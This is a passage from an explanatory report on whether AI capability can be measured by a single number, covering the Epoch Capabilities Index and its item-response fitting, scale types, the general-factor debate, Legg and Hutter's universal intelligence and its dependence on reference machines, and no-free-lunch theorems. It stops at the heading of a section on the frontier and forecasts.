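# Whether AI capability can be summarised as a single number

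## What it means to give AI capability one number

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often take the form "AI will reach level X by year Y", which treats AI capability as a single quantity that rises over time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) constructed such a quantity in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used results from 38 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare systems) to calculate one capability score for each of 179 AI models. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored about 2.65 on the original scale. The best models had been gaining around 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues extended that trend to project a score of about 4.4 by October 2028. They call the extrapolation naive, but it is much more exact than most forecasts of this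 kind.

Even so, "4.4 by October 2028" doesn't specify whose AI will have that score, what work it will be doing or how it will be measured. The trend line runs through models that were the best in the world when they came out, whichever company made them. Among the leading companies this hardly mattered in 2025, because the ten best models, which included some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a few months of progress at the current rate. It could matter a great deal for a firm or a state further back. The score also reflects the mixture of tasks in the 38 benchmarks, so a company that wants its invoices reconciled must guess how far that mixture resembles its own needs. Many of the scores came from outside sources, which generally ran different models in different harnesses (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions).

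From here on, *capability* means what a system, or a person or organisation using it, can reliably get done under stated conditions. The same model may therefore have more capability in a better harness or with a more practised user. A *domain* is a kind of work, such as mathematics, software engineering or computer use (operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard). An *actor* is the laboratory, state, firm or person who holds and uses a system. A *scalar* is a single number that places every system on one scale from less to more capable. Anyone who forecasts "AI capability" as a scalar therefore assumes that little is lost by leaving out the domain and the actor.

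*Shared infrastructure* means the benchmarks, software frameworks, code and model repositories, preprints and journals that research groups share. Without common tests, nobody could place two groups' systems on the same scale. Common standards may also keep the groups close in capability. In a 2008 exchange of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson argued that leaked information narrows the best product's lead over its competitors because rivals copy the best design, and that shared standards help them understand what has leaked.

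### Order, distance and purpose

People who disagree about whether AI capability is a single number are often answering different questions. One person doubts that systems can be ranked at all. Another accepts a ranking but doubts that the gaps between systems have a size, which they would need for "twice as much progress as last year" to mean anything. A third accepts both the ranking and the sizes but asks whether the ranking that suits a mathematician will also suit an office manager. A small invented example separates these three questions.

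| System | Maths | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 35 |

C has the lowest score in both domains, so its average is below those of A and B whatever positive weights someone puts on maths and computer use. We can therefore call C the least capable of the three without specifying the weights. The order of A and B depends on the weights. If maths gets a share *w* of the weight and computer use gets the rest, A's average is 90*w* + 40(1 − *w*), or 40 + 50*w*, while B's is always 60. A ranks above B only when *w* exceeds 0.4. With equal weights, A leads by 65 to 60, but with a third of the weight on maths, B leads by 60 to about 57.

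Mathematicians call a ranking of this sort a partial order, meaning that some pairs have a definite order and others have none because each system is better at something. A single number must still rank those unordered pairs or call them ties, and the result depends on how the domains are weighted, even if nobody chose the weights deliberately. Adding domains makes the problem worse, because a system that leads another in ten domains may trail it in the eleventh. Once each system leads in at least one domain, no further domain can give the pair a definite order.

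Everyday comparisons work the same way. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, Scott Alexander (2023) observed that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother on any test, from free weights to wrestling. There is no such clear answer for Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger, because one might win the boxing match and the other might lift more weight. "Stronger" is still a meaningful word, even though it doesn't settle the second comparison.

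Even if the order is settled, the gaps may have no size. Positions in a race form an *ordinal scale*, which records only which of two things is greater, so the winner may have finished a second or an hour ahead of the runner-up. Temperature in degrees Celsius forms an *interval scale*, on which equal steps mean equal differences. The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished the two by how far one may rewrite the numbers without losing information. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) illustrates his idea with length, which can be recorded equally well in inches or centimetres. Stevens held that we should rely only on statistics that remain valid when we switch between legitimate versions of a scale. Any rewriting that keeps the order is legitimate on an ordinal scale, but on an interval scale one may only multiply every number by the same positive constant and add another constant.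 For example, 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The two steps are still equal, but the ratios change, so 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10.

The scale that Ho and colleagues built has this freedom. Stretching all the capability scores or shifting them up fits their data equally well, provided that the benchmark difficulties change to match, so they fixed the unit and the zero by convention, using an older benchmark called WinoGrande. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. GPT-5's score is 66% higher, but it would be only 40% higher if the zero were one unit lower, so neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is. Differences between scores can be compared on this scale, and o1-mini, an OpenAI model released between the two, is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But that comparison depends on the statistical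 curve used to convert test scores into capability, and a different curve could space the models differently.

The spacing of scores can determine which system ranks first. The 40% threshold in the worked example depends on the assumption that ten percentage points are worth the same anywhere on a test. Many statisticians would prefer log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100. In log-odds, A's scores become 2.20 and −0.41, and both of B's become 0.41. A then ranks above B once maths has more than about 31% of the weight, so with a 35% weight on maths, B ranks first on percentages but A does on log-odds. C stays last on both scales.

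Not all statisticians accept Stevens's scheme. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that its users never dealt with the classical criticisms and ignore decades of work in data analysis. But one can find the underlying test useful without treating his scale types as laws about which calculations are allowed. If a claim about AI progress no longer holds when someone converts the scores to an equally reasonable scale, it describes the choice of scale rather than AI progress.

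The weights depend on what the system is for. A mathematician may put nine-tenths of the weight on maths and choose A, while an office manager may do the reverse and choose B. How often people face that choice with real systems depends on whether the systems' profiles differ in shape. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reports estimates of eight capabilities for a set of AI systems, whose profiles were broadly similar in shape but differed in overall level. Two of Google's Gemini 3 models had the highest estimates overall. The systems were generally strong in language and factual memory and weak in action planning. If that pattern is typical, the system ranked highest on a single scale will usually be the right one for the job. The ranking will not show whether that system is good enough, since some tasks rely on planning and nearly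 all the systems are weak at it.

A single number is harder to justify for specialised systems. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, uses the Epoch index to identify the frontier, meaning the most capable systems known at a given date. It repeats Epoch's own warning that narrower models "may receive low ECI scores, despite being very capable within their domain". This did little harm to the audit, because the results for two of its hypotheses pointed in the same direction on a scale based on human preferences in head-to-head comparisons and on a different average of benchmarks. Someone choosing a model for one specialised kind of laboratory work could not rely on the index to the same degree.

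### Two positions

Those who think one number loses little point out that abilities tend to rise together. Alexander argues that intelligence, like strength, is a bundle of useful correlations. He notes that verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, have a correlation of 0.72, close to the 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 and GPT-2 on both parts of the test. He also argues that a neural network that is larger, better arranged and trained on more data improves at a very wide range of tasks at once, which is a reason to expect the correlations to persist. Benchmark data give this position some support. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that a single statistical component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores across a set of frontier models, a pattern that psychologists would call a general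 factor.

On this view, pairs like A and B exist, but mostly among close rivals, such as Tyson and Schwarzenegger. A forecast several years ahead concerns much larger differences, closer to the one between Tyson and the grandmother. Alexander also concedes that one could fairly drop the word "strength" if arm strength turned out to have nothing to do with grip strength and neither helped in a fight.

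Critics accept the correlations but dispute what they mean. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found a positive correlation between every pair of benchmarks with enough data to compare. He distinguishes this pattern from the claim that one underlying ability causes it. Psychologists studying human intelligence test people from a natural population, whereas AI models are successive products, each designed to beat the last, so early models do badly at everything and late ones do well at everything. The models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and laboratories know the benchmarks and optimise for them. Each of these facts would make scores rise together even without a single underlying ability. Krakauer also found, in samples he acknowledges were small, that the leading factor changed with the models and tests he included, as one would expect if it were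 a by-product of how models are developed and tested.

Others reach a similar conclusion from how intelligence seems to work. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI models consist of several distinct functions, so the concept of intelligence has to be divided in the same way. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson compares intelligence to a toolbox. He says most of the value of tools lies in the specific ones, and he sees no reason for intelligence to be different.

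An older argument, about what intelligence is, underlies the statistical one. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call the two sides realists and pluralists. Realists hold that one universal process makes any system intelligent, and that systems can be compared by how closely they approach it. Pluralists think there are many such processes, each tied to its setting. Their example is the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. This method suits featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest, where an animal needs landmarks. A realist replies that ants and humans solve the same abstract problem, path planning, by different means. A pluralist thinks "path planning" is a description that human observers apply to two unrelated activities. Oldenburg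 and colleagues also object to pluralism that if every strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. They also describe mixed positions, such as believing in a single universal process but testing each domain separately because nobody has a universal measure that works.

On policy, according to the same account, realists tend to favour rules based on a system's general capability, while pluralists favour rules for each application, as in the European Union's AI Act, which sorts risks by where a system is used.

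Forecasters can use a single number for AI capability without knowing whether one universal process underlies it, and Alexander's argument relies only on correlations between abilities. Ho and colleagues write that the assumption behind their own scale, that one number can cleanly capture capability, is "of course not the case"; they adopted it for simplicity, to see whether the results would be informative. A number can be useful even if it depends on what is measured. A consumer price index depends entirely on which goods are in the basket, yet central banks use it to guide policy. A capability score becomes harder to rely on when the mix of models or tests changes. A laboratory may train for programming at the expense of everything else, a new benchmark may test something the old ones missed, or a research group may work in isolation and share no tests with anyone. The old ranking should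 still hold in these cases if abilities rise together for a lasting reason, but it may not if it was an effect of the old mix of models and tests.

This report uses ten cases to apply the two positions to particular systems, people and institutions. The cases range from a formal definition of intelligence to a debate about AI projects that share nothing. They help determine when a claim about AI capability can omit the actor, the domain or a common set of tests, and when omitting one of them changes the answer.

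## Universal intelligence, a single number by definition

A mathematician and an office manager may rank the same two systems differently because they weight the tasks differently. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence in a way that leaves no such choice to the user. They proposed counting a system's performance in every environment that a computer could simulate, weighted by a mathematical rule. They began by condensing definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that sentence mathematically.

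### From a sentence to a formula

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. The *environment* is whatever the agent interacts with. The environment sends the agent an observation and a *reward*, a number showing how good the agent's situation is. The agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Rewards let the tester set a goal for an agent that understands no language, much as treats do for a dog.

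In Legg and Hutter's example, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is correct. If the coins are fair, guessing "one" every time wins half the rounds, while guessing "zero" or "two" wins a quarter. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

An agent's success in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Researchers usually keep this total finite by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate, but they have to choose the rate, and their choice affects how far ahead the agent should plan. At a discount factor of 0.95 per step, an agent has little reason to plan far beyond 20 steps. Legg and Hutter avoided this choice by including only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.

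They also required environments to be computable, meaning that a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward. Infinitely many environments are computable, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler environments, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test.

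Universal intelligence measures an environment's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long random string almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment of complexity 3 has a weight of 1/8 and one of complexity 10 has 1/1,024.

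The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the permitted environments μ, K(μ) is the complexity of an environment and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in it.

Every agent that can send and receive signals has an expected reward in every environment, and the weights add up to no more than 1, so the formula gives each agent exactly one number between 0 and 1. Unlike an IQ, which compares a person with other people, this number doesn't depend on which other agents exist.

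The ranking also looks sensible for simple agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. A basic program that records which actions led to reward after each observation scores higher, and it scores higher still if it remembers two steps instead of one, or plans ahead. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights them by the same rule and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter didn't know where a human would rank, but they suggested that people might not score far above some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

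Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter argued that a definition differs from a test, and that mathematicians similarly define randomness without being able to test for it completely. On that view, every agent could still have a true score that tests only estimate.

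### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for chess can describe the game in a few bits, while a program in another language has to include all the rules. Legg and Hutter measure complexity on a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Different reference machines amount to different programming languages.

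Suppose agent A collects a total reward of 1 in environment 1, agent B collects a total reward of 1 in environment 2, and neither collects any reward elsewhere. Environments 1 and 2 have complexities of 2 and 5 on the first machine, and 5 and 2 on the second.

| Reference machine | Weight of environment 1 | Weight of environment 2 | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2^(−2) = 1/4 | 2^(−5) = 1/32 | 0.25 | about 0.03 |
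| Second | 2^(−5) = 1/32 | 2^(−2) = 1/4 | about 0.03 | 0.25 |

A is eight times as intelligent as B on the first machine, and the ratio is reversed on the second, even though neither agent has changed.

The *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice of machine can affect complexity. Any universal machine can simulate any other, so a program written for one also runs on another once a simulator of the first machine is added in front of it. The simulator's length does not depend on the program, so switching machines changes the complexity of anything by at most a constant number of bits, which depends only on the two machines.

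For long strings this is a strong guarantee, since a few hundred bits hardly matter to a string whose complexity is a million bits. But Legg and Hutter's formula uses complexity as an exponent, so adding a constant to the complexity multiplies the weight by a constant factor. In the example, the complexities change by three bits, which can multiply or divide any weight by eight. A's score falls by a factor of eight and B's rises by the same factor, so A goes from leading 8 to 1 to trailing 1 to 8. In general, if the constant is *c* bits, the theorem guarantees that A stays ahead only if its score is more than 2^(2*c*) times B's. With a constant of ten bits, A would need a lead of about a million to one. The environments with the shortest programs also contribute most of the score, and a few bits are a large change for them.

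Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple, and they reported that the order of their example agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. They had no proof of the general claim, and the invariance theorem doesn't prove it.

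### What Leike and Hutter proved

Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how bad the problem could be. They proved that with a suitable reference machine, AIXI can score almost zero while other agents score almost one. Their proof uses a slightly different version of the measure, which discounts later rewards and admits a wider class of environments.

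AIXI, built with some ordinary machine, must take some first action. An environment can be defined that gives no reward forever after that action and the maximum reward forever after any other. A new weighting gives this environment 99% of the weight and shares the remaining 1% among all the computable environments as before. Each of them still has some weight, so the new weighting meets the mathematical definition of a universal one. Under it, this AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

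They also proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine. For the agent that does nothing, that machine puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts, then withholds all reward forever. An AIXI built with this weighting would do nothing as long as it expected even a small reward, so it would never learn whether acting really ends all reward. That AIXI could score close to the minimum on an ordinary machine.

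Leike and Hutter proved that, when all computable environments count, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. This criterion needs no weights, but it therefore cannot give even a partial ranking of agents. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment treats them alike until they first act differently, then rewards the first agent forever and gives the second nothing, while another environment does the opposite. Deep Blue and AIXI therefore cannot be ranked this way unless somebody chooses weights.

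A defender of the measure can reply that these environments are absurd, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind them are unnatural. But it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. Requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine each have a short simulator for the other would not exclude a machine rigged to favour an agent that does nothing. A machine rigged to within 0.01 needs only seven extra bits to run programs written for the standard one. Simulating the rigged machine on the standard one requires a description of the favoured agent, but "do nothing" is a short description. The requirement also presupposes a choice of standard machine. Leike and Hutter report that an earlier attempt to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another failed because the calculation had no stable solution.

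They conclude that scores on this measure are "entirely subjective", meaning that they depend on the choice of machine. Their proofs show that some machines produce perverse rankings, but not that two sensible machines would rank real AI systems very differently. Legg and Hutter could still be right to expect broad agreement, but someone would have to check this for the particular machines and systems.

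Other critics reject the weighting rule itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but objects to using Occam's razor to justify the weights. Without the razor, there is no particular reason for the formula to favour short programs.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some people think that mathematical results called no-free-lunch theorems rule out general ability. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version for algorithms that learn from labelled examples. It assumes that there are finitely many inputs and *k* possible labels, and that every way of assigning labels to inputs is equally likely. An algorithm sees the correct labels for some inputs and predicts the rest. Every algorithm then has an expected error rate of (*k* − 1)/*k* on the inputs whose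 labels it hasn't seen. With two labels, every algorithm is wrong half the time on average, the same as tossing a coin.

A case with three inputs and two labels shows why. There are eight ways to label the inputs. Once an algorithm has seen the labels of the first two, only two of the eight remain possible, one in which the third label is "yes" and one in which it is "no". Both are equally likely, so no method of predicting the third label can do better than 50%. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that the theorem counts only unseen inputs because an algorithm could otherwise gain credit for reproducing the examples it was given.

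The theorem implies that no algorithm is better than another on average when all possible labellings count equally. An algorithm that does better than another on some labellings must do worse by the same total amount on the rest. The theorem doesn't imply that algorithms are equally good on the problems people actually have. Nor does it imply that specialists beat generalists, because under its assumptions a specialist also does no better than random guessing.

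The result depends nearly entirely on the assumption of equal likelihood, which means that the examples contain no evidence about the remaining cases. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) shows that at most about one in a thousand strings of ones and zeros of a given length can be described in 11 fewer bits than the string itself. If every string were equally likely, almost all data would be noise. Photographs of cats and dogs are different, because an animal that looks like the labelled cats usually is a cat. According to the same paper, the learning problems that matter in practice share a great deal of structure, and neural networks are well suited to it.

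That paper also describes a second version of the theorem, which makes no assumption about how likely each problem is. In this version, every learner does badly at some task that another learner performs perfectly. This rules out an algorithm that is best at everything, but the task a good learner fails at may be one that nobody will ever meet.

Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't conflict with either version, because its weights are far from equal and favour environments with patterns that an agent can learn. But anyone who answers the theorem by saying that real problems are not equally likely must say how likely they are before ranking two learners that each win on some of them. Saying that real problems have structure excludes the uniform distribution but leaves many others, just as saying that simple environments count more leaves many reference machines.

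### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

Two prominent AI researchers argued publicly about these questions in 2025. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. For example, he said, humans play chess poorly compared with computers because they lack the memory to search through many possible moves.

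Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he argued that, given enough time, memory and data, the architecture of a general system could in theory learn anything computable, and that human brains and large AI models come close to this. He thought it more remarkable that people with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

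LeCun and three co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if brains could compute anything in principle, limited time, memory and attention confine them to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. They would rather judge AI by how quickly it learns new tasks and how wide a range it can learn.

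Both sides accept that finite systems specialise, so much of the dispute is about whether "general" should describe what a system could learn with unlimited resources or what it can do with the resources it has. Hassabis uses the first sense, which is little help in ranking systems. By that standard, two systems are equal if both could learn anything computable with unlimited time and memory, even if one takes an afternoon over a task and the other a thousand years. When time and memory are limited, the systems can differ, and which one ranks higher may depend on the task.

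Goldfeder and colleagues also list Legg and Hutter's definition as "Not Feasible", because no finite system could be strong in every computable environment. This is a good objection to universal intelligence as a target for engineers, but a weaker one to the measure, which also scores weak agents and gives very complex environments almost no weight. Goldfeder and colleagues then argue that a finite supply of energy, divided among infinitely many tasks, leaves almost none for each. That assumes an even division and ignores learning that helps with many tasks, such as learning to read. They also criticise the definition for emphasising ability over adaptability, but an agent that learns faster collects more reward in Legg and Hutter's environments and so scores higher.

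### Generality as a second number

A system that does easy things in every field can have the same average score as one that does hard things in a single field. Legg and Hutter discuss the C-Test, a set of letter puzzles by the computer scientist Hernández-Orallo. Each puzzle's difficulty is calculated from a computable variant of Kolmogorov complexity. In one of the easier puzzles, the sequence a, d, g, j continues with m. A later proposal, which uses results from the C-Test among other data, replaces the single score with two, *capability* and *generality*. Capability has a narrower meaning there than in the rest of this report.

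The method assigns every task a difficulty, then plots the share of tasks an agent solves at each difficulty. Capability is the area under this curve. Generality depends on how closely the curve resembles a step, where the agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it.

Suppose two hypothetical agents attempt tasks whose difficulty runs evenly from 0 to 10. The first solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. The second solves half the tasks at every level, perhaps because it can do algebra but not geometry. Both solve half the tasks overall and have a capability of 5. Generality is one divided by the *spread*, which is the square root of *C*(2*D* − *C*), where *C* is capability and *D* is the average difficulty of the tasks solved. *D* is 2.5 for the first agent and 5 for the second, so their spreads are 0 and 5. The first agent's generality is therefore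 infinite, and the second's is 0.2.

If two agents are both perfectly general, the more capable one solves everything the other solves, so one number would rank them without losing information. When generality is low, a more capable agent may still fail at tasks that a weaker one solves easily. The proposal therefore offers a way to check how much a single number leaves out for a given set of tasks.

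The data include clear cases of high capability without much generality. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer programs solved letter puzzles. Two of the programs, which looked for regular steps through the alphabet, solved some difficult puzzles and had high capability. But they were less general than most of the people because they failed on easy puzzles with other patterns. Another 496 people took a separate maze test. No single statistical factor accounted for much of the variation between them, yet some individuals were very general. The general factor that psychologists study describes a population, so it can't show whether a particular person or system is a specialist.

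However, measured capability depends on the scale of difficulty. Another of the tests covered 419 programs that sorted 150 iris flowers into three species. A neural network had the highest capability when a flower's difficulty was defined as how many of the ten most similar flowers belong to other species. A linear discriminant, a much simpler statistical method, came first when difficulty was defined as how many successive questions a decision tree needs to classify the flower.

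## The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number from many benchmarks

In the iris test, which program came first depended on how researchers had defined a flower's difficulty. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the same results it uses to score the models, rather than defining difficulty in advance. Epoch AI explained when it launched the index that a model counts as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models score badly on it.

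Epoch AI wanted an index because no single benchmark can compare models across the whole period, from early ones to the most recent. A benchmark *saturates* when the best models all score close to the maximum, and it then can't show which of them is better. Epoch AI says this tends to happen within one to three years. New benchmarks can be too hard to distinguish between older models. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, either. Ho and colleagues used 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but had scores for only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible pairs, about a fifth.

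Examiners face the same problem when students sit different exams. They often use *item response theory* (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from the results. Ho and colleagues adapted it by treating each benchmark as one long question, because only an overall score is published for many benchmarks.

### From test scores to a scale

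The method predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As its capability rises further, its score climbs quickly at first and then flattens towards 100%.

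Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives an example. Let α be 1, and suppose one model scores 88% on a benchmark and another scores 27%. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the stronger model is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty. Since σ(−1) is about 0.27, the weaker one is 1 unit below it, so the two models are 3 units apart.

The same arithmetic can compare models that have no test in common. Suppose the stronger model also takes a harder benchmark, again with a slope of 1, and scores 27%, while a newer model scores 88%. The newer model is 3 units above the stronger of the original pair, and so 6 units above the weaker one, which never took the harder benchmark. But if the model that took both benchmarks was unusually good at the kind of work in the easier one, the estimated distance between the other two will be wrong.

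Real benchmarks have different slopes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. On the scale Epoch now uses, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark separates models of similar capability well, but only over a narrow range.

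Nobody knows any of the three numbers beforehand, so a computer estimates them all at once. There are 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. A convention fixes two of these 255 numbers, leaving 253 unknowns, with about five benchmark scores per unknown. Ho and colleagues started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. The computer then adjusted them to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values. It used no information about a model's release date, developer or training compute. Nothing in the equation requires estimated capability to rise over time, so the steady rise that Ho and colleagues found is a result of fitting the data.

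Epoch has since replaced this procedure with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for each number instead of a single best fit. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says the change gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. Epoch publishes the average of each model's range as its score, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. It scores a model only if at least four of its benchmark results lie between 10% and 90%, because results near 0% or 100% carry little information about the model's capability.

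The index's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they were on the original scale. Epoch stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two anchors have no margin of error, and every other model's margin of error describes its position relative to them. The anchors were 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one original unit equals roughly 24 points on the index.

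Ho and colleagues' equation, which gives each model one capability number, accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in the scores it was fitted to, on benchmarks with more than 40 results. They also refitted it 100 times with randomly chosen benchmarks left out. The median estimated rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend doesn't depend on a handful of tests. However, this check could not detect a bias that most of the tests share, and Ho and colleagues think their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

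They also looked for signs that laboratories train their models to do well on well-known tests. They compared benchmarks for which a leading laboratory had ever published a score with those for which none had. Models came out only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to between two and three months of progress, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Because the index treats a whole benchmark as a single question, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make it count twice, even though the questions and answers would be the same. This flaw makes the index depend partly on how test designers package their questions.

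### What a point is worth

The example with 88% and 27% used the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. If the line is as steep as the logistic curve is at its midpoint, each unit of capability adds 25 percentage points, and the two models are 2.4 units apart instead of 3. The model with 88% is still ahead. The change from 3 to 2.4 wouldn't matter if every gap shrank in the same proportion, since that would only change the unit, but comparing a few more scores shows that the proportions differ.

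| Step in score | Gap on the logistic curve | Gap on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 50% to 88% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 88% to 97% | 1.5 | 0.4 |

Suppose four successive models had these four scores. On the logistic curve, the last improvement is 1.5 times the size of the first, while on the straight line it is less than half the size. The models rank in the same order on both, but which improvement is larger depends on which one is used.

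The benchmark data do not clearly show which curve is right. In Ho and colleagues' tests on results held back from the fitting, the straight line explained 86.8% of the variation and the logistic curve 86.4%. Two standard criteria for choosing between statistical models slightly favoured the logistic. The evidence was clearer in chess, where rating officials moved from a bell-shaped curve to the logistic because weaker players won more often than the old curve predicted. Lewis notes that AI results near the top and bottom of a benchmark are too noisy for a similar test.

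Epoch AI says that the scale is linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. If the logistic curve fits, ten points multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the model starts. That factor is about eight on ARC-AGI but only about two on WeirdML, so even then a point does not mean the same thing across benchmarks.

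Lewis compares the index to IQ. Test designers convert ranks into IQ scores by assuming that intelligence follows a bell curve, so the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal by definition. He argues that the logistic curve sets the distances between AI models in the same way. He admits that this has little effect on the broad picture. Replacing every model's ECI score with its rank produces a similar graph, because the scores and ranks have a correlation of about 0.97.

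Ranks would still be a poor measure of progress. If a laboratory released one greatly improved model after six months, the top rank would rise by one place, but if it reached the same model through a hundred small releases over that period, the top rank would rise by a hundred.

Lewis's deeper objection is that the index measures success at benchmark questions, and nobody has shown that mathematical ability, for instance, increases in proportion to that success. The objection would hold even if all benchmarks had the same slope. One unit would then multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every test, which would give the scale a clear meaning, but only as a measure of benchmark success. He draws on an odd result in Ho and colleagues' paper. When they included older models, the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 about 1.0, although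 many people had found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that people had seen more intermediate models before GPT-5, or that the sparse early data had distorted the estimates. Lewis thinks there was no reason to expect the gaps to match anyone's impressions.

One commenter on Lewis's essay wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him. Another pointed out that temperature scales had similar problems. Thermometers based on different physical effects can disagree everywhere except at the points where their makers calibrated them to agree, and engineers manage by checking whether a measure predicts the outcomes they need. By that standard, the index can be useful for some predictions without being a true scale of capability. Denain, the second author of Ho and colleagues' paper, commented on Lewis's drafts, though Lewis says this doesn't imply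 agreement.

### The frontier and its use in forecasts

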